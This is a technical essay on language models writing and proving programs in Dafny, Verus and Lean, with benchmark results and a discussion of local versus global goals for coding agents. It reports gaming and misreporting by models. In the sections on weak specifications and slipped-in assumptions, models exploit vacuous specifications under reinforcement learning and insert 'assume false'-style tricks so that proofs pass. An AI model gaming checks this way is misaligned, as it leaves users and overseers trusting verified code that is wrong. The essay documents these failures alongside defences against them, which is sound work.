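A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input the specification allows, whereas a comparison with a reference output checks only the inputs somebody tries. To get a proof, programmers can refine the specification into code, using rules that each preserve correctness, or write the code first and then prove that it meets the specification. Language models now help with both, and in 2026 they became good enough at writing proofs that much of the remaining risk lies in what the proofs assume.

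### Refining a specification into code

Refinement starts from a Hoare triple whose program is still missing. This one specifies the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to n:

{n ≥ 0} S {s = n(n + 1)/2}

S stands for the code still to be written. Each refinement rule replaces a missing piece with a programming construct, which may contain smaller missing pieces. A rule also has side conditions, which someone must prove. Three rules are enough here:

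1. The composition rule splits S into two parts and requires a condition that holds between them. The programmer chooses n ≥ 0, i = 0 and s = 0. The assignment rule then fills the first part with `i := 0; s := 0`.
2. The repetition rule turns the second part into a loop that runs while i < n. It requires a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop and after every pass. The programmer chooses 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = i(i + 1)/2. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the invariant becomes the exit assertion.
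3. Only the loop body is missing now. It has to add 1 to i and keep the invariant true, so s must grow from i(i + 1)/2 to (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. The difference is i + 1, which gives the assignments `i := i + 1; s := s + i`.

The programmer calculates the last line from the invariant instead of guessing it and running tests. This is Dijkstra's correctness by construction with a fixed set of rules.

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had models write the assignments and function calls that the rules leave open. A developer still chooses the rules and the invariants. In one example, `i` is the position of the largest of the first `j` elements of an array, and the next element, at position `j`, is larger, so the missing code is `i = j`.

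One study tested four models on 57 specifications from earlier case studies. The best, Claude, got 46 right (80.70%). All four did better than the existing synthesis tool, which searches for code with a solver but supports only simple assignments and mathematical expressions. The tool's code is guaranteed to meet the specification, whereas a model can return wrong code. That matters less here because a verifier checks the side conditions of every step and would reject the wrong code. The pieces of code are small, though, so the result doesn't show whether models could choose the rules and invariants themselves.

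### Proving code that already exists

In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes ordinary code and adds the conditions to prove. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, use the same sum as their example. This is one way to write it:

```dafny
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
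    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
  {
    i := i + 1;  // move to the next number
    s := s + i;  // add it to the sum
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the entry assertion and the `ensures` line is the exit assertion. Unlike runtime assertions, they cost nothing when the program runs, because Dafny proves them beforehand. The loop may run any number of times, so the verifier can't follow each pass. It checks three things about the invariant instead:

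- **It holds when the loop starts.** Both i and s are 0, and 0 = 0 × 1 / 2.
- **One pass preserves it.** The verifier assumes only that the invariant holds and that i < n, then proves that the invariant holds again after the body.
- **It gives the required result when the loop ends.** At that point i is no longer less than n, and the invariant limits it to at most n. So i equals n, and the exit assertion follows.

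Together these make a proof by induction on the number of passes. Dafny also checks that the loop stops. The loop must stop because n − i falls on every pass and can't go below 0.

If a programmer swaps the two lines in the body, s grows by i instead of i + 1, and the second check fails. The program is wrong, since `Sum(2)` would return 1 instead of 3. But Dafny also rejects the correct program if the programmer deletes `i <= n` from the invariant, because the verifier can then prove only that i is at least n when the loop ends. A model given an error message therefore has to work out whether to repair the code or the proof.

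### How often models succeed

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and usually five attempts to write both the code and the proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. These rates are only roughly comparable because each language had a different set of problems.

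*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by specifying the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. These are harder than most of the earlier tasks. For example, inserting an item into a balanced tree requires a proof that the whole tree stays balanced. With up to 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 31 of the 77 in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean.

Breen and colleagues' system, AxDafny, passes Dafny's error messages back to the model for up to 20 attempts. It solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt, but only 28% of the hardest 50. On a different benchmark, where the model only had to restore missing invariants and assertions to existing code, it succeeded on 92.7% of 782 programs.

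The newest result is on VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competition problems in Rust, each with a specification and a working program. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the programs correct in Verus on its first attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all the programs correct (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Proving the 1,325 theorems took 35 hours and cost $1,792.

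| Test | What the model writes | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Code and proof | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues, February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash | Code and proof | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | Code and proof | 56% | | |
| The same, on existing programs | Proof only | 93% | | |
| VeriContest, May 2026, GPT-5.5, one attempt | Proof only | | 14% | |
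| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026, Opus 5.5 | Proof only | | | 100% |

The last two rows aren't quite comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt, while Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean any number of times in between. But most of the improvement seems to come from the models. Under the benchmark's own Verus protocol, Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. With the same Lean tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts on a sample of ten theorems, and its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

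These functions are still short, and experts had already written their specifications. On larger programs, a narrower property is easier to prove than full correctness. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

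### Why success depends on the language

Dafny and Verus turn the program and its conditions into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, which searches for a proof. For `Sum`, the model has to supply the two invariants, and the solver does the algebra. In Lean, the model usually has to write the proof too, including the induction and the facts that each step uses. Lean has commands that automate parts of this, but the model has to choose which one to use and when.

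Zhao and colleagues found that the models failed differently in each language. In Dafny they could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Verus, which adds proof annotations to Rust's strict rules about memory, they often couldn't write code that the verifier could read. In Lean they struggled to find the right steps and sometimes used commands or lemmas that don't exist.

A solver that searches for proofs automatically can run for hours on a problem that looks simple, so experienced users learn to write code that suits the solver (ImperialViolet, *We have proof automation now*, 2026). Written proofs avoid this problem but used to take a lot of work. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation.

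Models now do much of the work of proving that programs meet their specifications. In July 2026, several models could prove four properties of a function in a Lean decompressor, such as that every table it builds has the right size, in about 20 minutes. They first had to rewrite part of the function, because its original style made proofs harder. When a proof fails in Lean, the model can see the exact statement that remains to be proved, which is more useful than learning that a solver ran out of time. Dafny led in 2025 largely because it required little written proof, an advantage that matters less for a model that writes proofs well.

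### Proofs about GPU kernels

A GPU kernel usually comes with a ready-made specification, the PyTorch code that it replaces. In November 2026 Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, presented a system that proves the two equivalent, whereas the usual check samples a few inputs. People first define in Lean what each GPU instruction does and test the definitions on real hardware. A fixed program then translates each kernel into Lean, and the proof has three stages:

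1. Lean checks that the kernel has no data races. Between two barriers, which are points where threads wait for each other, no thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes.
2. A model divides the kernel into segments, such as the body of a loop, and proves that the divided version does the same as the original.
3. A model proves, segment by segment, that the result equals PyTorch's.

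The absence of races lets the later stages treat the threads as if they ran one after another. Otherwise the proof would have to cover every order in which thousands of threads could run. Zhang and colleagues tried four smaller models on twelve basic kernels in three GPU languages:

| Kernels proved, out of 12 | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 |
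| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Opus 5.5 finished the proofs for all five harder kernels, which combine several operations, and GLM 5.3 finished one. The failures occurred when a model couldn't finish a proof within its budget, so a missing proof is weak evidence that a kernel is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also planted a single error in each of 42 copies of kernels that LARK had verified, and LARK rejected every copy.

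They then took ten kernels from widely used open-source projects and adapted them to LARK's limits. LARK verified nine. The theorems apply to the adapted versions, and the adaptation slightly changed the meaning of nine of the ten kernels, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

LARK rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from Karpathy's llm.c project, because of a real data race. One thread reads an output cell while another writes to it, with no barrier in between. The kernel never uses the value it reads, so the output is always right and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. LARK also rejects harmless races because it checks only which locations the threads access. Tests can also miss a harmful race. If a matrix multiplication lacks a barrier, one thread may overwrite data that another still needs, but the threads may happen to finish in the right order every time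 on the tester's GPU.

LARK treats all numbers as exact, so its proofs don't cover rounding or overflow. It also models memory as unlimited, so a verified kernel could still write outside the memory it was given.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) addresses the rounding problem by reasoning directly about 32-bit floating-point numbers. One of the kernels included ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Opus 5 wrote code that returned 0 if the number was less than 0 and otherwise returned it unchanged. This is correct for real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which isn't less than 0. The kernel therefore returned negative zero unchanged, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns an ordinary zero. The proof failed, and Opus 5 corrected the kernel.

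Opus 5 proved the calculation equivalent for all 30 kernels in the test, and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. A separate verifier, VerCors, confirmed that the threads and memory accesses were safe in 23 kernels from each model. Both checks passed for 22 of Opus 5's kernels and 11 of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

These proofs need several assumptions. The Lean proof concerns a version of the kernel without parallel threads, so it applies to the real kernel only if there are no races, and VerCors couldn't show this for every kernel. The proof also treats functions such as the exponential as unknown but identical in PyTorch and the kernel, although they may round differently if PyTorch runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU. Browne and colleagues also trust the program that translates the kernels into Lean and the solver that completes many of the proofs. Because rounding depends on the order of additions, that order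 is part of the specification. Many fast kernels add in a different order to save time, so they couldn't be proved to meet it.

### Specifications that are too weak

Models have been worse at writing specifications than programs. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92% of the problems but a correct specification for 48%.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for generating Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for the HumanEval exercises. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no exit assertion, so Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The example in the system's prompt had test cases but no exit assertion, and the model followed it.

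They also report that only 1.9% had an exit assertion that referred to a separately written specification. This figure slightly overstates the problem, because an assertion written directly into the program can be just as strong.

An exit assertion can also look adequate without being so. One of their examples amounts to this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
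  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the program, although it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], because `MaxCorrect`, despite its name, requires only that the result isn't negative. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which every program must have an exit assertion that refers to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its proved programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, though faulty tests or errors in the translation to Rust could explain some.

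Training can teach a model to look for gaps in specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The share of accepted programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model make repairs, training raised the share from 9.7% to 31.1%.

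A specification that a model writes for existing code can copy the code's bugs, just as a unit test can. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a generated specification would have let a faulty program pass. For each of three models, more than half of these specifications had followed the faulty code (82% for GPT-5.5), and the rest were too weak.

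Even a good specification usually leaves out speed. Breen and colleagues translated 127 proved programs for easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original competition tests. Only 38 passed, while the other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. None gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the translation into Python, but the agents had also chosen slow algorithms that were easy to prove correct.

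### Assumptions slipped into the proof

Proof languages also have ways to skip a proof. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, and in Lean, `sorry` takes the place of a missing proof. The most powerful assumption is `assume false`, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the body of `Sum` ended with that line, the function could return 42 for every input and Dafny would accept it.

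Zhao and colleagues found models doing this when they had a language model check verified programs for such tricks and for algorithms simpler than the task required. With this check, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny fell from 55.8% to 40.3%. They don't report how much of the drop came from cheating and how much from simpler algorithms, which may be harmless if the user cares only about the result.

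A few mechanical rules stop most of these tricks. AxDafny rejects any file that contains `assume` or one of three similar features, and any file that drops an entry or exit assertion from the original. A language model then checks for subtler changes, such as a redefined condition that is always true. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem, including those in the lemmas it uses. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the list contained nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and the theorem's statement was byte-for-byte unchanged.

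Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a proof's list of axioms matters. Lean's `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the result as proven. But for one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code didn't match the logical definition. Given an enormous starting position, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. This contradiction allowed a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepted as correct. The problem was visible in the list of axioms, which had a fourth entry created by `native_decide`. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

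### Bugs outside the proof

The best-documented search for bugs in a program that models both wrote and proved examined lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. According to Lean (2026), lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite. Its main theorem is that compressing any data up to a certain size and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem alone would be a weak specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it. The tests and further proofs about the compression format rule out such functions.

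kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. A Claude agent, which received the code without the theorems, ran it more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The program crashed on a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes, because it tried to reserve that much memory. The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more. Every Lean proof about a running program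 assumes this code is correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the bug.

The proof checker must also be trusted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, and advises running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Checking the same proof with several independently written programs helps protect against checker bugs, because a false proof would have to exploit a fault that all of them share. The slides from Lean list checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean.

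The proof may also be about a version of the program written in another language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 describe a software library in Lean and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They agree that this is a good way to find bugs, but a proof about the Lean description doesn't show that the library is correct, because the two may differ. Serbanuta and colleagues tested for such differences by running their Lean translations of 105 Rust programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original program.

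### Checking the specification

A tester can check a specification by running it on inputs paired with outputs, to see whether it accepts the correct outputs and rejects the wrong ones. `MaxCorrect` fails this test because it accepts 0 as the result for [5, 3, 7]. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications this way. For the rest, the benchmark had no suitable tests, or the tests couldn't finish or gave no clear answer, in some cases because the specification contained conditions over too many values to try. An AI agent reviewed these remaining specifications, checking every one in some groups and a sample in others, and found no errors.

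These tests miss some mistakes. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of errors in 10% of the specifications in the VERINA benchmark, even though its developers had tested them. For their own benchmark, they had experts write and review the specifications. For some of the hardest tasks, they also showed that removing any one condition from the specification would let a wrong program through. A specification for sorting, for instance, must require the output to contain the same elements as the input, or a program could return any sorted list.

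*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three descriptions of the same function: its code, its formal conditions and its documentation. Dafny checks that the code satisfies the conditions. In each of the other five checks, GPT-4 writes one description from another, and the software compares the result with the original version. Given only `MaxCorrect`, which requires just that the result isn't negative, GPT-4 would almost certainly write a function that doesn't find the maximum. The mismatch with the original code would expose the weak condition.

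On a set of textbook programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It also found six wrong programs in a collection written by people. The incorrect examples were deliberate mistakes in small functions, so Clover may not reject every incorrect program when the programs are larger. Clover also can't detect a misreading of the request that all three descriptions share.

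## The argument that local goals suit language models better

The argument for giving a coding agent local goals, such as types, assertions and unit tests, instead of a global goal has four premises:

1. A local failure names the place to fix.
2. An early failure stops the model from building later code on a mistake.
3. Local checks are fast and repeatable, so the model can try many times.
4. Parts that meet their local goals combine into a correct whole.

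The first three are mostly true, though they seem to matter less for stronger models. The fourth holds only when the local goals fit together, and the checks on the parts don't establish that by themselves.

### The arithmetic of 500 parts

Suppose a program has 500 parts and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. By Dijkstra's formula, a complete attempt is right with probability 0.98^500, or about once in 24,000 tries. If the only check is a test of the whole program, and the model starts again after every failure, it writes about 12 million parts on average before the program works. If each part has its own check, the model rewrites only the parts that fail, so it writes about 510 parts on average (500/0.98).

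The figure of 510 assumes that errors are independent, that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, that the local checks are perfect and that correct parts always make a correct program. If the errors are related, local checks save less work. In the extreme case, where the 500 parts are either all wrong because of one misreading or all right, a complete attempt is right 98% of the time.

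Imperfect checks matter more. If a check misses a fraction m of the errors, an attempt at a part produces a correct part that the check accepts with probability 0.98, and a wrong part that it accepts with probability 0.02m. The probability that all 500 accepted parts are correct is then (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02m))^500. The last column below assumes that a perfect test of the whole program follows, and that the model starts again if the program fails.

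| Errors the local check misses | Chance that all 500 accepted parts are right | Parts written before the program works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 510 |
| 1% | 90% | 565 |
| 10% | 36% | 1,400 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 81,000 |
| 75% | 0.05% | 1 million |
| All | 0.004% | 12 million |

A check that misses one error in ten lets through one wrong part on average, which is enough to spoil most programs. Tests written by models can miss far more. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, they missed at least three quarters of the less obvious faults.

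The figure of 12 million is also unrealistic, because an agent seldom starts over from scratch. A complete attempt contains ten wrong parts on average, and an agent that can find them has to rewrite only those. If it can compare intermediate results with a reference, about nine comparisons narrow 500 parts down to one, so finding ten errors takes about 90 comparisons. The advantage of local goals therefore depends mostly on how easily the agent can trace a failure of the whole program to one part. The agents compiling Linux couldn't do this until Carlini let them compile some files with GCC and the rest with their own compiler.

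### Naming the place to fix

Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, directly tested whether telling a language model where an error is likely to be helps it fix the code. After each failed test run, a small separate model predicted which line contained the error, based partly on the language model's uncertainty about each word it had written. GPT-4o mini solved 50.3% of the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench with test results alone, and 54.9% when it was also given the suspected line. On the more practical tasks of BigCodeBench, the rate rose from 53.8% to 58.5%. In a separate test, the small model's first choice was the right line only about two thirds of the time, so a more reliable location might help more.

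A location can also mislead. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 one attempt each at repairing 572 pieces of faulty Python code, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| A mixture of four of the other kinds | 63.6% |
| Advice from a model that had seen the correct code | 62.9% |
| Results of the failing tests | 57.9% |
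| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Warnings from pylint | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that hadn't seen the correct code | 48.8% |

The benchmark labels the pylint warnings "compiler feedback", but pylint is a linter that reports style problems and possible bugs. Its messages often point precisely to places unrelated to the fault. In one example, the code passed too many arguments to a function. The test's error message identified the mismatch, and the model fixed it. Pylint warned about unused arguments instead, which was worse than no information because the model tidied those up and left the fault in place.

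Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of this experiment and again found that test results were the most useful feedback in Python. They then tried Java, with a real compiler. GPT-4o mini repaired 47 of 50 programs that didn't compile when it was given the compiler's messages, and 46 when it was told only that the code was wrong. It repaired 41 of 50 programs with faulty logic when it was given test results, and 43 when it was told only that the code was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant.

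The Java result is weak evidence against compiler messages, because they could add little information in this task. GPT-4o mini had also planted the errors, and 92% of those that stopped compilation were syntax errors, which a model can usually see by reading the code. The Java tests also gave little information, since they reported only that some condition was false, without the expected and actual values. None of these experiments separately tested feedback showing how a program's output differed from a reference program's, so they don't compare local and global goals directly.

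The best objection is that strong models can find the faulty code themselves. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 200 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Even when the agents were told not to run tests and the projects' dependencies were missing, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time. This is a looser standard than finding the right line, since a file can be thousands of lines long. But it suggests that being given a location helps these agents less than it helped GPT-4o mini.

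### Stopping an error before other code depends on it

If every part builds on the ones before it, a mistake spoils everything that follows. With a 2% error rate, the first wrong part comes at about part 50 on average, and a model that checks only at the end then writes some 450 more on top of it. More frequent checks limit the waste. Suppose the model checks each block of parts when it is finished, and has to rewrite the whole block if anything in it is wrong:

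| Parts in each block | Parts written in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 510 |
| 10 | 612 |
| 50 | 1,373 |
| 100 | 3,770 |
| 500 | 12 million |

The argument is a reason to test at intermediate stages, but those stages can be fairly large, because checking after every ten parts takes only a fifth more work than checking after each one. The check at each stage can be a comparison with a reference.

Real projects fail this way. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) attributes 21.0% of failures in agent-built software to earlier features the agent had implemented wrongly. Cuadron and Gupta's agents also failed about twice as often when they started from broken code.

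But the same study of end-to-end projects traces most failures to requirements that the agents left out, misread or didn't verify properly. An early check can't prevent such a failure if the model writes the check from the same misreading. Early compiler errors have a similar limit. With them, Opus 4.8 ended up with fewer programs that didn't compile, but hardly any more that were correct.

### Trying many times

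Suppose a local check takes one second and a test of the whole program takes ten minutes. Then 510 local checks take less than nine minutes, while 90 runs of the whole program take 15 hours. Regehr reports that agents also handle slow tools badly, stopping some too early and waiting a long time for others that will never finish. His ideal check is fast, deterministic and local, with output that is easy to interpret. A compiler warning should give the column as well as the line, and a verifier should give an input that breaks the condition instead of just reporting that it found no proof.

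Repeatability matters because random failures accumulate. If one test fails at random 1% of the time, an agent can run it again. But if a correct program must pass 500 such tests in the same run, at least one will fail in more than 99% of runs, and the agent may start changing code that was right.

The retries succeed much more often with feedback. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had to add contracts and proof annotations to 110 Dafny programs. It solved 51.8% with five fresh attempts and 90.0% when it saw the verifier's messages after each failed attempt. So a retry without feedback is less likely to succeed than the 500-part calculation assumes, because the parts that fail tend to be the hard ones.

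Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) achieved further gains with more specific feedback in *SkillForge*. Their software sorts Dafny's errors into four kinds, each with its own repair prompt. If a loop lacks an invariant, for example, the model writes only the invariant. With GPT-5.5, Dafny accepted 91.6% of 178 programs, compared with 77.5% when the model reasoned step by step and then received plain error messages. The model also wrote the specifications, so Dafny's acceptance doesn't show that all these programs do what the user asked. Smaller models gain less from compiler errors, about 3 to 4 percentage points in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026).

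More attempts don't always help, because a repair can break something else. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes agents that rewrite old business software, with a validator that sends corrections back to the model. The corrections raised the score on three of eight programs from 0% to between 25% and 53%. On another program the score fell from 75.8% to 12.1%, as each correction introduced new errors, and the average over all eight hardly changed. The paper recommends keeping the best version so far instead of the latest. An agent can do that only if it reruns the earlier checks after every repair, so each attempt needs more than one local check. Dai and colleagues also found that most of the gain from feedback came within two or three rounds.

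### When correct parts make a correct whole

Suppose a program runs n parts in order. Part i has the entry assertion Pᵢ and the exit assertion Qᵢ. The program as a whole starts from condition A and has to achieve the goal G. Correct parts make a correct program if all these implications hold:

A ⇒ P₁, Q₁ ⇒ P₂, Q₂ ⇒ P₃, …, Qₙ ⇒ G

Each part then starts in a state it can handle and leaves one that the next part can handle, and the last state satisfies the goal. Each exit assertion has to include any earlier facts that later parts still need. If one implication fails, every part can be correct and the program still wrong, as with these two Python functions:

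```python
def distinct(l):     # exit: the values in l, without repeats
    return list(dict.fromkeys(l))

def median(l):       # entry: l is in ascending order
    return l[len(l) // 2]
```

Both functions meet their contracts. `distinct([1, 1, 2])` gives [1, 2], and `median([1, 2, 3])` gives 2. But `median(distinct([3, 1, 2]))` gives 1 instead of 2, because the exit assertion of `distinct`, "without repeats", doesn't imply the entry assertion of `median`, "in ascending order". A type checker accepts the combination because `distinct` returns a list of integers and `median` takes one.

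Sorting the list in `distinct` and adding "in ascending order" to its exit assertion repairs the join, but the last implication can still fail. If the user wanted the median of all the values, the answer for [1, 1, 1, 2, 3] should be 1, but the program removes the repeats and returns 2. No check on either function can find this error, because it is in how someone divided the task.

Some checks test the implications automatically. A compiler verifies that the type each function returns fits the place where the program uses it, so the parts fit together as far as their types describe them. Dafny does the same for contracts. At every call, it has to prove the called function's entry assertion, and all it can use about earlier calls is the exit assertions of the functions called. A short Dafny test that calls a function can therefore expose a weak exit assertion, such as the one that let `Max`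 return 0, even after Dafny has verified the function.

Unit tests often replace neighbouring components with mocks, simple stand-ins that return whatever the test's author expects. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) points out that such a test never exercises the real interaction. If a model writes the mock, it tests the code against its own assumption about the neighbouring component.

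### How often the parts fail to combine

Models have been bad at writing contracts that fit together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, removed the contracts from Dafny programs of two to five functions and had models write them again. Models had verified more than 58% of programs on earlier single-function benchmarks. On 300 programs in which each function's output feeds the next, the best model verified 2% within eight attempts. An earlier version of the benchmark averaged 3.2 functions per program. If each function had an independent 58% chance of being verified, about 17% of programs of that length would pass, so length alone doesn't explain the drop to 2%.

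The functions were also harder than those in the earlier benchmarks, which probably explains some of the rest. But Xu and colleagues also describe contracts that fail as expected from the implications, when one exit assertion is slightly too weak to imply the next entry assertion and the failure spreads along the chain. Models have since improved, and the 2% is probably out of date. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result on DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

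Tools that enforce the implications do better. *ConVer* (2026) describes a system in which models write function contracts for C programs from the top down, and a checker verifies that the contracts combine. The system verified 82% to 96% of 45 programs, depending on the model, but only 46% to 62% of a harder set.

Ordinary software rarely has such a checker. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026) describes a model's Rust rewrite of the database SQLite, which the user KatanaLarp tested. The program compiled, passed all its tests and could read and write SQLite's files, but looking up a row by its primary key, the value that identifies it, was 20,171 times slower than in the original. The rewrite contained a correct search through a B-tree, a structure that finds a key in a few steps even in a large table. But the query planner, which decides how to carry out each request, never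 used it for these lookups. Tests of the search and the results could both pass because no goal required the planner to call the search or limited how long a lookup could take.

Another SQLite imitation, described in *building sqlite with a small swarm*, is a less clear case. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote about 19,000 lines of Rust that passed 282 unit tests, also written by models. A reader pointed out that joining NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, to the text "hello" gave "NULLhello" when SQL requires NULL, and that comparing NULL with 5 crashed the program. These faults may come from untested parts rather than from parts that didn't fit together.

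Names can also fail to match. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) had models write replacements for Python libraries from specifications, then ran tests that people had written for the originals. A module for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36 tests, and one for locking files passed none of 13, though both were valid under their own contracts. The specifications had left the names of functions and parameters open, and the models chose names that differed from the originals. This fault is easy to repair, but a program that expected the original library wouldn't have run.

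### Regehr's case against unchecked freedom

The slow database shows what can happen to a quality that no check covers. Regehr argues more generally that if a model is free to do some aspect of a job badly, the user can't trust it to do that aspect well. The remedy is to "take away the freedom to do the job badly" by adding an automatic check for each quality that matters.

His best example comes from compilers. LLVM tries to work out which bits of a number it can know before the program runs. A transfer function does this for one operation, taking the known bits of the inputs and returning the known bits of the result. Suppose x and y are four-bit numbers, x ends in 0 and y ends in 1. Writing "?" for an unknown bit, these are three possible answers for x + y:

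| Answer | Sound? | Precise? |
|---|---|---|
| ???? | Yes, because it claims nothing | No, because it misses the last bit |
| 0000 | No, because 2 + 1 is 3, or 0011 | It claims to know every bit |
| ???1 | Yes | Yes, because no other bit is certain |

A function that always answers "unknown" passes any soundness check, and one that reports a definite value for every bit gets a perfect score for precision. Using both checks leaves only functions that give as much information as possible without being wrong. Codex alone had been "not bad" but not great at writing transfer functions. When Regehr gave it a tool for each check, it produced better ones than he had seen in LLVM or in his group's earlier work without language models, though they were rather large because he had set no limit on size.

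Regehr gives no figures for this comparison, and one expert's success with one kind of function is limited evidence for a general rule. Codex's decent work without the tools also shows that a model doesn't always do badly on qualities nobody checks. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that nobody can rely on an unchecked quality. Claude's C compiler, another example, contained elaborate optimisations that made little difference to the programs it produced, and Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found at least one that did nothing. Regehr suggests that counting the instructions those programs execute would have given Claude something to improve, though he calls this speculation.

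Some qualities have no good automatic check. Regehr lists software architecture, duplicated or needlessly complex code, the polish of a user interface, and much of security. An agent once gave him an elaborate system for coordinating threads in a part of LLVM that has only one thread, and the code would have passed any test of its output. Fuzzers find many security holes, but they may miss incorrect use of a cryptography library.

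JustHTML, a Python library that reads web pages, shows that a project with excellent tests can still have design problems. Stenström (2025), in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, reports that the library passes the entire html5lib test suite, which covers the complicated rules for handling broken HTML. During development, though, the agent created such a poor architecture that it got stuck. Stenström led it through the restructuring by hand, and later added a fuzzer and speed checks. Willison quotes a developer who says that, unlike design, "Implementation has a right answer, at least at a local level".

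Regehr's rule supports adding more checks, but they don't have to be local. The soundness and precision tools examine one function at a time, but an instruction count covers a whole program, as does testing a compiler with random programs from Csmith, which he also recommends.

### The case for a global goal

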